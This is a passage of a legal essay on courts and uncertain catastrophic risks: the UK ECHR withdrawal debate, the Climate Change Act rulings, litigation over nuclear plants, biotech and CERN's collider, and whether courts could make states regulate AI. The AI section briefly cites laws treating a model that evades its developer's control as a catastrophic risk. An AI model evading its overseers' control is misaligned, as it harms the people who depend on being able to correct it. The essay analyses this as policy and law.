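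Labour won the election and has kept Britain in the Convention. In the House of Lords in January 2025, the minister Lord Ponsonby said that the government would never withdraw. He answered Lord Callanan's complaint about the Swiss ruling by saying that the government would help to develop the Convention's environmental case law. At Labour's conference in September 2026, the Northern Ireland secretary promised to "stand by" the Convention (Self, 2026, *Chris Bryant*). In November 2025, however, Labour proposed legislation to narrow how judges apply Article 8, though only in immigration cases.

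The Conservatives hardened their position in opposition. In June 2025 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, asked Lord Wolfson, the shadow attorney general, whether Britain could carry out five groups of policies while remaining in the Convention. He advised that the Convention put significant obstacles in the way, and on 4 October the party made withdrawal its official policy (Conservative Party, *Conservatives Announce ECHR Exit Policy*, 2025). PoliticsHome's *Tory MPs Told To Sign Pledge Supporting Leaving The ECHR* (2026) reported on 17 November 2026 that the party was asking its MPs to pledge support for withdrawal. Ten days later Badenoch extended the demand to every candidate at the next election.

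### Climate compared with migration

The legal advice that the Conservative Party (2025) published shows how much the climate ruling mattered to this decision. Lord Wolfson organised the 185-page advice around five tests, and Ekins was among those who helped with it.

| Test | Subject | Pages | His conclusion about the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Borders | Immigration and asylum | 41 | Substantial limits; the most urgent changes are needed here |
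| Veterans | Legal claims against former soldiers | 25 | A fundamental constraint |
| Fairness | Social housing and benefits | 13 | A more limited role |
| Justice | Protest and sentencing | 11 | Excessive limits |
| Prosperity | Climate change and infrastructure | 23 | A limited role so far; serious concern about future climate cases |

The Swiss case takes up about five of the 23 pages on prosperity, and much of that is about Eicke's dissent. Lord Wolfson called the Convention's effect on infrastructure and climate policy "more peripheral" than its effect elsewhere. He also doubted that leaving would greatly reduce legal challenges to building projects, because most rely on other laws. In *Finch* (2024), for instance, where nobody relied on human rights, the UK Supreme Court held that a council had to consider the emissions from burning oil before it allowed a company to extract the oil.

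Page counts are a crude measure, but Badenoch's explanation supports the same conclusion. She said leaving was necessary "to protect our borders, our veterans, and our citizens", according to the BBC's *UK will leave ECHR if Tories win election, Badenoch says*. Reform's earlier pledge also put pressure on her party. The Conservatives would very probably have adopted the policy even if Switzerland had won its case.

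Lord Wolfson thought the climate ruling could lead to many more lawsuits, partly because pressure groups might gain the right to sue in British courts. The Human Rights Act allows only "victims" to bring claims, but he cited a barrister's suggestion that judges might reinterpret the word to include associations. He also declined to dismiss the judgment as an outlier, since the Court had decided it by an overwhelming majority and the Court's case law was still developing. Ekins, by contrast, had stressed how far the judgment departed from the Convention.

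### The Climate Change Act in the High Court

British judges had already ruled against government climate policy without relying on human rights law. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with support from all the main parties. The Act required an 80% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050, and a 2019 amendment raised the target to net zero. The government must set a carbon budget for each five-year period after taking advice from an independent expert committee. Ministers must then prepare policies they believe will meet the budgets and explain them in a report to Parliament.

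In July 2022 the High Court held that the government's net zero strategy did not comply with the Climate Change Act 2008. Officials had calculated that the policies whose effects they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the budget covering 2033 to 2037. But they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, so he could not properly judge whether the plan would work or how to make up the remaining 5%. The report to Parliament left out this information too.

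The government produced a new plan in 2023, and on 3 May 2024 the High Court ruled that it was also unlawful. The minister had assumed that every policy would succeed in full, although the papers he was given did not justify that assumption and contained too little information about the risks. Both judges applied a duty in the Act and left the government to write a better plan, without choosing a target or a policy themselves.

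When the second ruling came, 24 days after the Swiss judgment, ministers complained that a court case about process was a poor way to make progress on climate change. This was much milder than accusing judges of taking over politicians' role. In April, de Fossard had called an earlier High Court defeat "unfortunate" but accepted it because it applied British law, which Parliament can change, whereas he considered the Strasbourg ruling a direct attack on democracy. Flesher likewise wrote that politicians cannot put strong targets into law and then complain when courts enforce them.

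### Does a statute protect judges from criticism?

These reactions support the idea that judges face less objection when legislators have supplied the standard, but the two rulings also differed in other ways. The High Court is a British court and reviewed how a minister had made a decision, whereas the Strasbourg Court is international and ruled on what a country's climate laws must contain. Critics might have reacted just as mildly to a British court that applied the Convention, or to any court that reviewed only how a decision was made.

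Lawsuits under the Act have also drawn criticism. Tettenborn's *The courts can't solve climate change* objected to a case in which Friends of the Earth and two individuals challenged the climate adaptation programme that the Act requires of the government. It presented the case as part of a wave of environmental "lawfare", the use of lawsuits as a political weapon. This is imperfect evidence against the idea, because the claimants relied on human rights as well as the statute. The High Court dismissed their claim in October 2024. Lord Wolfson used the same word about legal challenges to infrastructure generally, most of which have nothing to do with the Convention.

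The dispute over Rwanda suggests that a statutory standard gives judges little protection when they block a policy that matters greatly to the government of the day. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda was unlawful. The judges were British and relied partly on Acts of Parliament, but the government still responded with a new Act that required courts to treat Rwanda as a safe country.

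Someone who dislikes a High Court ruling on carbon budgets can ask Parliament to change the Climate Change Act, without having to argue that the judge had no right to decide. How carefully Parliament considered the standard also matters. The House of Commons approved the change to net zero in 2019 after about 90 minutes of debate and without a recorded vote. That is enough to make the target law, but it is weaker evidence of a considered democratic choice than a long debate or a referendum would be.

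### The reply from the ruling's British defenders

Jessica Simor, the Swiss women's barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in May 2024 that Britain had little to fear from the judgment. In her view the Climate Change Act already met all the Court's requirements, since it provides for carbon budgets, published plans and access to a court. She thought the ruling even helped Britain, because a country that cuts its emissions shares in the harm when others do not cut theirs.

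Lord Sumption disagreed, pointing out that the British Act, like the Swiss one, sets the goal in law but leaves most of the methods to later regulations. But Britain also had a carbon budget and targets for the years up to 2030, which Switzerland lacked, so Simor's reading is more convincing. Nikki Reisch, who also defended the ruling at the hearing, said the main question for Britain was whether it would carry out its plans, which its own courts were already examining.

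Joanna Cherry, who chaired the committee, said that the Court's rulings under Article 8 had helped to secure equal rights for gay people when most voters might have refused them. Lord Sumption answered that sexuality falls within private life on any ordinary reading of the article, whereas environmental protection does not. Cherry herself observed that climate change affects everybody, not just a minority. Her example is a good argument against the view that courts should never overrule a majority, but it does not show that the Court was right to do so on climate policy.

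*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation in the European Court of Human Rights* offers a more direct reply to Ekins. It argues that the judgment broke new ground on causation and on who may sue, but otherwise fits the Court's earlier environmental cases. On that view, Ekins is right about two important parts of the ruling but wrong to describe the whole duty as an invention.

### Repealing the Act

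The Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act. On 27 November 2026, Badenoch demanded that the party's candidates commit both to repeal and to leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, as Self (2026) reports in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR*. The party is in opposition, so the Act remains in force.

The two promises are connected. If Britain repealed the Act but stayed in the Convention, it would lose the carbon budgets on which Simor relied, and claimants could cite the Swiss judgment against it. Lord Wolfson similarly thought that repealing the Environment Act 2021 outright would be more open to such a challenge than using ministers' existing powers to loosen it. British judges could not stop Parliament from repealing either Act, but the Strasbourg Court could find that Britain had violated people's rights.

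This weakens the contrast De Fossard drew. He accepted the High Court's ruling because Parliament could change the law behind it, but after the Swiss judgment Parliament can no longer abandon that law without legal risk. Critics can fairly call this a loss of democratic control. Defenders can answer that human rights exist to set a minimum that a majority may not remove, and that Parliament may still replace the Act with a different framework. Their answer is strongest if Parliament repeals the Act and puts nothing in its place. It is less strong if Parliament passes a weaker law with a later date for net zero, because the European Court of Human Rights would then have to decide whether that law was too weak, even though British voters had chosen it knowing what they were giving up.

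## How courts have handled fears about earlier technologies

Judges in climate cases can rely on science that governments have accepted. In earlier disputes over nuclear power, genetic engineering and particle physics, judges often had less evidence to rely on, because the grave harm people feared had never happened and experts disagreed about whether it could.

### Kalkar and residual risk

On 18 December 1972, German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes, at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The administrative court hearing the case thought parliament should have set more specific rules for this technology than those in the Atomic Energy Act, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

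In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court considered a complaint that parliament had left too much to officials, not that judges were taking over parliament's role. The court agreed that only parliament could decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the decision affects citizens' lives so deeply. But it held that parliament had made that decision in the Atomic Energy Act and did not have to declare separately that it accepted the risks of fast breeder reactors. Nobody could yet know whether the technology would prove useful or harmful. The court said there were no legal criteria for settling that question, so judges should not substitute their assessment for that of the politicians.

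The judges added that the constitution may oblige parliament to revisit its original decision if unforeseen developments cast doubt on it. A legislature could breach this duty by doing nothing, although the judges left it mainly to the political bodies to decide when a danger had become probable enough to require action. Parliament changed course in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and set closing dates for Germany's reactors. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2016) largely upheld that law too, so its deference has protected decisions both for and against nuclear power.

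The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". If Parliament had referred instead to generally recognised technical rules, officials would only have had to find out what most engineers accepted, but the rules would have lagged behind new research. The judges approved of the stricter wording because it obliges officials to keep up with science, whereas a fixed limit might soon be out of date. Its drawback is that officials, and judges if there is a dispute, must work out what it requires at any given time.

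The judges held that officials may license a reactor even if they cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of damage must be as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower it must be. Lawyers call the remaining danger the *residual risk*, and the court expected citizens to bear it as part of living in a technological society. The judges left the executive to decide how low the probability must be, such as whether to accept one serious accident in a million years of operation or only one in ten million.

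### Living near a Swiss reactor

In 1990 the operator of the Mühleberg nuclear plant, near Bern, applied to extend its licence and raise its output by 10%. More than 28,000 people objected, including ten residents of villages four to five kilometres away, who said the plant had serious, irreparable construction defects. The Swiss government rejected the objections in December 1992, and Swiss law allowed no appeal to a court.

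In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the residents complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they had been denied access to a court. Switzerland replied that the question was highly technical and that only politicians should bear responsibility for the answer. The judges did not accept that technical complexity in itself keeps a dispute out of court (§ 37). They considered the government's task, checking whether the plant met conditions laid down by law, closer to a judge's work than to general policy-making.

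The residents still lost, by twelve votes to eight. The majority held that the residents had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and, "above all, imminent" danger (§ 40). Judge Pettiti, whose dissent six others joined, asked whether local people had to be irradiated before they could go to court. He and Judge Foighel, who dissented separately, accepted that governments may decide whether to use nuclear power, but thought judges should be able to check whether a particular plant meets its licence conditions.

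Twelve people living near another Swiss plant, Beznau II, brought a similar case with better evidence. Their report from a German research institute found the plant's safety systems seriously flawed compared with those of newer reactors. In *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights reached the same result as before. The judges noted that the government had relied on safety bodies independent of the operator, and that later international inspections had tended to support those bodies (§§ 49–50). They also called the regulation of nuclear power "a policy decision for each Contracting State". Judge Eicke later drew on these nuclear cases in his climate dissent.

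Imminence is a poor test for this kind of danger. A badly designed reactor can run for thirty years and then fail within hours, so by the time an accident is imminent, it is too late for a lawsuit to help. The Beznau residents made the related point that the right to a hearing adds very little if people must prove the danger before a court will hear them.

The Court's remark about policy is more persuasive, but it does not address the Mühleberg residents' complaint. In September 1990 Swiss voters rejected a gradual exit from nuclear power and approved a moratorium on new plants. Those votes showed strong democratic support for continuing to use the existing plants, but voters were not asked whether Mühleberg's cooling system met the legal standard.

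### The frontiers of science in American courts

American judges faced similar uncertainty in *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the case Vermeule relied on. They reviewed the assumption that buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity, though nobody had yet built a permanent store. A federal appeals court rejected the assumption, but the Supreme Court unanimously reinstated it.

The justices did not find that the assumption was true. They noted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and had deliberately overestimated some other releases to compensate. The justices called for deference, but courts still had to check that the agency had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice.

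In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the same court decided whether a scientist could patent a bacterium he had engineered to break down crude oil. Opponents warned that genetic engineering might spread disease and pollution, reduce genetic diversity and devalue human life. The court allowed the patent by five votes to four. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the judges were "without competence to entertain these arguments", whether to dismiss them as fantasies or to act on them. He reasoned that Congress could investigate such dangers in a way that courts could not. He also doubted that refusing a patent would stop the research.

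The four dissenters also appealed to Congress, arguing that it had never authorised patents on bacteria and that the court should have waited until it did. Both sides claimed to defer to the legislature, yet they reached opposite results. When a legislature has not clearly addressed a new technology, a judge who defers to it must still decide what to do in the meantime. The case is only weak support for courts staying out of disputes over inaction, because nobody had asked the judges to order any regulation.

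One of the opponents, the activist Jeremy Rifkin, had more success with a narrower claim. Scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to make frost less likely to form. The National Institutes of Health, the federal agency that funds medical research, approved the experiment in 1983. Rifkin's organisation sued under the federal law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act.

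In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court upheld an order halting an experimental release of bacteria until the agency that approved it had assessed it properly. The main concern was that the bacteria might spread, which the agency had addressed only with a brief statement that few would travel and that those would struggle to survive. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the environmental law requiring the assessment must not get lost in "the brisk frontiers of science". But the court did not find the experiment dangerous, and it lifted the trial judge's wider ban on approving other releases.

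The two agencies fared differently because one had put its doubts on the record and the other had barely addressed the main objection.

### A claim that the Earth would be destroyed

The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring-shaped machine beneath the Swiss-French border, smashes particles together at very high energies. It belongs to CERN, a physics laboratory that Germany and other European states run jointly. Before the collider started, a few critics warned that it might create a microscopic black hole that would slowly consume the Earth.

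A German woman living in Zurich said that CERN's collider could, in the worst case, destroy the planet in less than five years. She asked the courts to make Germany use its position in CERN to limit the collider's energy until experiments had disproved this. The lower courts refused, and in February 2010 the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined to hear her complaint.

The court's general principles favoured her more than the result suggests. The judges said that the greater the possible harm to life or health, the less probable it needs to be before the state must act (§ 12). The Strasbourg test of imminence has no such sliding scale. The court also said that science must practically rule out an apocalyptic outcome. If experts are discussing a comprehensible way in which a catastrophe could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions, and if it is taking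 part in the activity, it must stop (§ 13).

But a claimant has to show that there is a danger at all, and the court set conditions for doing so (§§ 15–16, 23–25):

- She cannot simply issue a warning and demand that the state refute it.
- She has to deal with the arguments against her theory, at a technical level appropriate to the field.
- General distrust of physics is not enough, and neither are supporting ideas that contradict well-tested knowledge.
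- The chain of events she predicts must be one that other people can check independently.

The woman failed these conditions. Parts of her theory were unpublished and, by her own account, nobody had worked them out even in outline. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report, the court found that she could not coherently explain what would lead to the disaster. The size of the alleged disaster did not excuse her from explaining it (§ 26). The judges explained that in the nuclear cases everyone had agreed radioactivity was deadly and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it, whereas here the dispute was about whether the danger existed.

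These conditions are reasonable, because without them anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a terrible enough result. They also do not require proof that the disaster will happen, so a claimant with a published theory and serious scientific support could meet them.

Such a claimant would then face a different obstacle, because the court left it to the government to weigh competing scientific opinions and said that judges cannot settle a scientific controversy (§§ 19–20). Officials must consider all tenable findings and carry out a risk analysis, but they may rely on well-tested knowledge. They do not have to act just because the majority of scientists cannot disprove a purely theoretical minority view. In practice, the government therefore largely decides whether a doubt is reasonable enough to trigger its own duty to act. This works well if the experts advising it are reliable. The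 woman complained that the government had adopted a reassuring assessment without examining it, but the judges did not look into who had written it or what the writers stood to gain.

### Judging the assessors

Johnson (2009), an American law professor, had already argued in *The Black Hole Case* that courts should ask exactly that. The paper began with the failed lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider in several countries. A Swiss court had dismissed one because treaties give CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights had refused an urgent request in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, a federal judge had ruled that the United States was not involved enough for its environmental law to apply, though she wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists". When Johnson wrote, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe. An appeal in the Hawaii case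 failed in August 2010 because the claimant had shown no "credible threat of harm", according to Calamia (2010), in *Judge: Man Can't Sue Over LHC's Potential "Destruction of the Earth"*.

Johnson thought that a court should be willing to decide, but that its usual tools would break down. He illustrated this with a calculation by Richard Posner, an American judge, about an older collider on Long Island. Posner subtracted from the value of the research both the cost of the machine and the expected cost of a disaster, which is its probability multiplied by the loss:

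- Research over ten years was worth $2.1 billion.
- Building and running the collider cost $1.7 billion.
- A one-in-a-million chance of losing $500 trillion, Posner's discounted value for human extinction, cost $0.5 billion.

The calculation showed a loss of $100 million for the collider. Johnson then replaced two of the guesses with others he considered just as reasonable. With the research valued at $3 billion and extinction at $180 trillion, the result was a gain of $1.1 billion. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the method fails, because any probability above zero makes the expected cost infinite.

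He proposed that judges who cannot assess the science should instead assess how likely the scientists are to be wrong. They would ask whether the underlying theory is too new to trust, whether the safety study may contain errors, whether group pressure or wishful thinking affected its authors, and whether those authors had a stake in the result. Serious doubts on any one of these points could justify halting a project.

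He used the collider to illustrate all four. Physicists had changed their explanation of why it was safe. In 1999 they said such machines would be too weak to make black holes. After other theorists questioned this, they said any black holes would evaporate. When that too came into doubt, a 2008 study argued that if such black holes were dangerous, certain old, dense stars would not have survived. The argument depended on observations of eight stars, and the data on five came from a single paper.

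Johnson borrowed his argument about errors from the Oxford researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's estimate holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so the full probability of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a study puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the study is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Safety studies contain mistakes. Physicists who assessed the Long Island collider had described a bound of one in 5,000 on the chance of catastrophe as a comfortable margin, and revised their paper after another physicist objected.

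Three of that study's four authors had an interest in the machine because they planned to run experiments on it. Johnson found that CERN's 2008 review was no more independent. He compared it to a drug company asking its own employees to approve its product.

His approach suits judges' skills. They routinely assess the credibility of witnesses, and they can order an organisation to hand over internal documents that might show whether it suppressed doubts. But evidence of bias only gives a judge reason to trust a reassurance less. It does not show that the danger is real, since a physicist who wants the experiment to go ahead may still be right about the physics. Critics may be biased too, because they enjoy the attention or are attached to their own theory.

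The proposal might also stop too much. Nearly everyone who understands a new technology works in the field, so most safety studies would look suspect. For example, Johnson's preliminary assessment was unfavorable to CERN, even though he thought the chance of disaster was very slim and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

Johnson did find a precedent for stopping a dangerous activity. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), an American appeals court ruled for a railway that wanted to stop a mine from removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above its tracks. Experts disagreed about the danger and a fatal landslide was unlikely, but the judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". However, mountainsides were already known to collapse, and the German judges later distinguished reactors from black holes for much the same reason.

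Johnson's questions would help courts more in deciding whether to order an independent assessment than in deciding whether to ban a project, because an assessment leaves the final choice with the government, as the order in *Heckler* did. The Strasbourg judges had already used a modest version of the idea when they checked that Switzerland's nuclear inspectors were independent of the plant's operator. The German judges could have asked the same question about the collider without having to learn any physics.

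### Do later safety records vindicate the judges?

The feared disasters have not happened. Given the later history of each case, this is weaker evidence than it first appears that the judges were right to leave decisions about the technologies to others.

| Dispute | What the court did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Kalkar reactor | Left the choice to parliament | The reactor was complete in 1985 but never got a licence to operate |
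| Mühleberg and Beznau II | Left safety to the Swiss government | Mühleberg closed in 2019; neither plant had a major accident |
| American nuclear waste | Accepted the assumption of no releases | The country still has no permanent store for waste from power stations |
| Engineered oil-eating bacterium | Left the wider dangers to Congress | Modified microbes and crops came into wide use without the predicted disasters |
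| Frost-resistant potatoes | Halted the experiment until officials assessed it | Field tests went ahead in 1987 without apparent harm |
| CERN's collider | Left the assessment to the government | The collider has run at close to its full energy since 2015 |

The Kalkar reactor never operated, so the fears about it were never tested. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* explains that the project ended in March 1991 because the party governing the region had turned against nuclear power. The assumption about sealed waste is also untested, because no sealed store exists.

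The other records are too short to provide much evidence about rare disasters. A machine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world each year would pose an intolerable risk, yet it would have a 98.5% chance of running for fifteen years without doing so. Fifteen safe years would be almost as likely as if the risk were zero. Johnson added that some theories involve a black hole that grows slowly, so nobody would notice it at first. No record could show that the critics had been right, because nobody would have survived to make it.

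A much better reason to think the collider is safe is that natural particles have been striking stars and planets at higher energies for billions of years, and those stars and planets still exist. Scientists had made that argument before the German court ruled, and if the decision was right, it was right because of the evidence available in 2010, not because the following years were uneventful.

Japan's experience shows the danger of relying on records like these. In 1992 its Supreme Court upheld the licence for the Ikata nuclear plant, holding that judges should look for unreasonable flaws in the experts' safety standards and review rather than assess the plant's safety afresh. Before 2011, lower courts ruled against reactors only twice, and higher courts overturned both rulings. Someone surveying those cases in 2010 would have concluded that deference had worked well. In March 2011 three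 reactors melted down at Fukushima. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator, the kind of problem Johnson wanted judges to look for. A bolder court could have asked how independent the regulators were, even if it might not have foreseen the tsunami.

Likewise, the potato experiment's safe outcome does not show that the court was wrong to demand an assessment. The judges had found only that nobody had properly examined the risks, not that the bacteria were dangerous. The tests went ahead after some delay, under closer supervision.

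Regulation also explains part of the good record. Swiss inspectors required improvements at Beznau II, and American officials had safety rules for genetic research before the patent case reached the Supreme Court. In most of these disputes, judges deferred to an authority that had studied the danger and could still act on it. An accident-free record under those conditions is some reason to trust a working regulator, but hardly any reason to trust a government that has not examined the risk. The National Institutes of Health, the one agency here that had barely examined the risk, lost its case.

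## Can a court judge AI risk as it judges climate risk?

Governments accept that the climate is warming dangerously, but experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a disaster on a similar scale. Anyone who wants a court to make a state regulate AI therefore needs a legal argument that works while the danger is uncertain. The fullest one is in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), which argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

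### A duty to act before the evidence is complete

The argument starts from the precautionary principle. In its best-known version, the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has since spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and now covers AI. They compare AI with climate change in 1991, when the science was less settled. Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators that year that "the proof, we fear, will kill us" and that small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence.

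They acknowledge in their footnotes that this extension is open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle requires states to act or only allows them to. In an asbestos dispute, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. If the principle only permits action, it could help a parliament that restricts AI defend itself against a trade complaint, but it would not help someone who sues a parliament for doing nothing.

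Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on the right to life to argue that states are required, and not just permitted, to regulate AI risk. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody has yet died. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to natural disasters, so the threat does not have to come from a person. Druzin and colleagues conclude from such sources that a state must keep assessing the risks of AI and have laws and officials to control them, for example through licensing and supervision. They leave open what form the regulation should take.

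The precedents offer stronger support for a duty to guard against known hazards than for a duty to act on disputed ones. The European cases involved cyanide from a Romanian gold mine, methane at a Turkish rubbish tip, and a reservoir and mudslides in Russia. Nobody doubted that these hazards could kill people. The courts had to decide whether officials had taken enough care, which the German judges in the CERN case treated as a separate question from whether a danger exists at all.

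The precedent of *Billy v. Australia* (2022) only partly supports the view that a danger need not be imminent. The Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that lay 10 to 15 years ahead. It upheld the islanders' claims on other rights but rejected their right-to-life claim, partly because Australia still had time to protect them.

### Who would hear the case

Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it may be hard to find a tribunal with power to hear a claim about precaution alone, whereas human rights courts and committees already hear climate cases. The article contains little about how those bodies would weigh conflicting evidence on AI.

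It also overestimates how many of the relevant governments those bodies can reach. Most companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are in the United States and China. The United States has never accepted the binding jurisdiction of an international human rights court, and it does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. China has signed but not ratified the treaty that the Committee monitors. American courts are not an easy alternative, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence.

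The European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, where Mistral is based, but probably not from people elsewhere in Europe. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the Court refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other states over emissions, because the applicants were not within those states' jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, a Swiss resident could not sue Britain for failing to regulate a company in London. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which took a broader view of cross-border harm.

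As a result, most people who can take their government to an international court live in a country with no frontier developer to regulate.

### Five points of comparison

Before ruling against Switzerland, the Strasbourg judges accepted as fact that there were "sufficiently reliable indications" that human-caused climate change exists and seriously threatens human rights (§ 436). They also accepted that states know this and can act, that limiting warming to 1.5°C would lower the risks, and that current efforts fall short. A court hearing an AI case would need similar findings.

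| | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific authority | The IPCC, founded in 1988, whose summaries governments approve line by line | Two recent expert bodies; opinions on loss of control vary widely |
| Measurable quantity | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Training compute, a rough guide that goes out of date |
| Agreed target | The Paris temperature goal and national dates for net zero | None |
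| Causal account | Scientists have measured the main links | Early links observed, later ones forecast |
| Remedy | A percentage cut by a date, with the means left to the state | Easy to word and enforce where the developers are, but with no agreed level |

### What scientists can tell a judge

The closest counterpart to an IPCC assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

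The IPCC does not recommend policies, but its scenarios connect emissions to temperatures, which gave the Dutch judges in *Urgenda* their range of emissions cuts. Nobody has produced a comparable scenario connecting an amount of AI development to a probability of disaster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among the subjects that still need research.

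The United Nations also has a panel of independent scientists from all its regions, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The main warning of its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it.

A judge could reasonably conclude from these reports that serious scientists see a danger and that governments know about it. Those conclusions would match some of the findings in the Swiss judgment. But the judge could not learn from the reports how large the danger is or which limit would reduce it. This may change, since the IPCC had been working for 27 years when Urgenda won its first ruling, whereas the first edition of the AI safety report appeared in January 2025.

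Surveys of experts do not fill the gap. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also write that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. But that figure comes from a separate survey, in which about half the respondents gave an answer that high and the median was 5%. Either number is alarming for a risk of extinction, but both measure what researchers believe, and a judge could not examine the reasoning behind an average of several hundred opinions.

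### Counting computation

Developers give a model its abilities by training it on large amounts of data. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations this takes, is the nearest thing AI has to a tonne of carbon dioxide, and legislators already use it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

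These laws have made part of the argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* out of date. Druzin and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that existing regulation did not address the existential threat, citing the California governor's veto of an earlier bill. California's law, passed later in 2025, counts a model that evades its developer's control as one source of catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess. A claimant in either place could still argue that the law does too little about the problem, but no longer that it fails to address it at all.

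Lawmakers use both thresholds to decide which developers must assess and report risks, not to mark a safe limit. Companies may train larger models if they follow the rules. The thresholds are a rough measure, but using them this way is sensible because a large model is more likely to need checking. A court that treated either threshold as a ceiling would give it a meaning that lawmakers did not.

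The number is also a poor measure of danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but AI developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would take only an eighth as many two years later, about 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is well below California's threshold.

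Training compute also doesn't account for what happens after training. A developer can give a finished model more time to work on each problem, connect it to the internet or run a thousand copies at once. Legislators can adjust for some of this. The European Commission can revise its compute threshold, and from 2027 a Californian department must recommend updates every year. A court could revise a threshold only if somebody brought the case back.

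Compute has one practical advantage over direct measures of danger: a regulator can estimate it before a training run begins. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent proposals for international agreements and suggested a treaty based on a compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and management. Public AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. Even under this proposal, experts would decide whether to stop development after examining the particular model, whereas a judge setting a compute cap would have to decide without that examination.

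### A treaty without a number

Judges in climate cases could point to targets that politicians had already accepted, but no international agreement limits how capable AI may become or defines how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect once five parties, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Its requirements are general. Article 16 requires states to manage the risks of AI systems and, in its fourth paragraph, to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

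A claimant could ask the Strasbourg judges to read the right to life in light of that paragraph, much as they read Article 8 in light of the Paris Agreement. But the paragraph only requires states to consider a ban, and each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible. The treaty also excludes national defence and largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which would leave out most training runs. The states that have ratified it will supervise it through a conference rather than a court.

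At most, a judge could fairly conclude from this treaty that governments accept a duty to examine the question. This matches the best-supported part of Druzin and colleagues' argument, the continuing duty to assess risks.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

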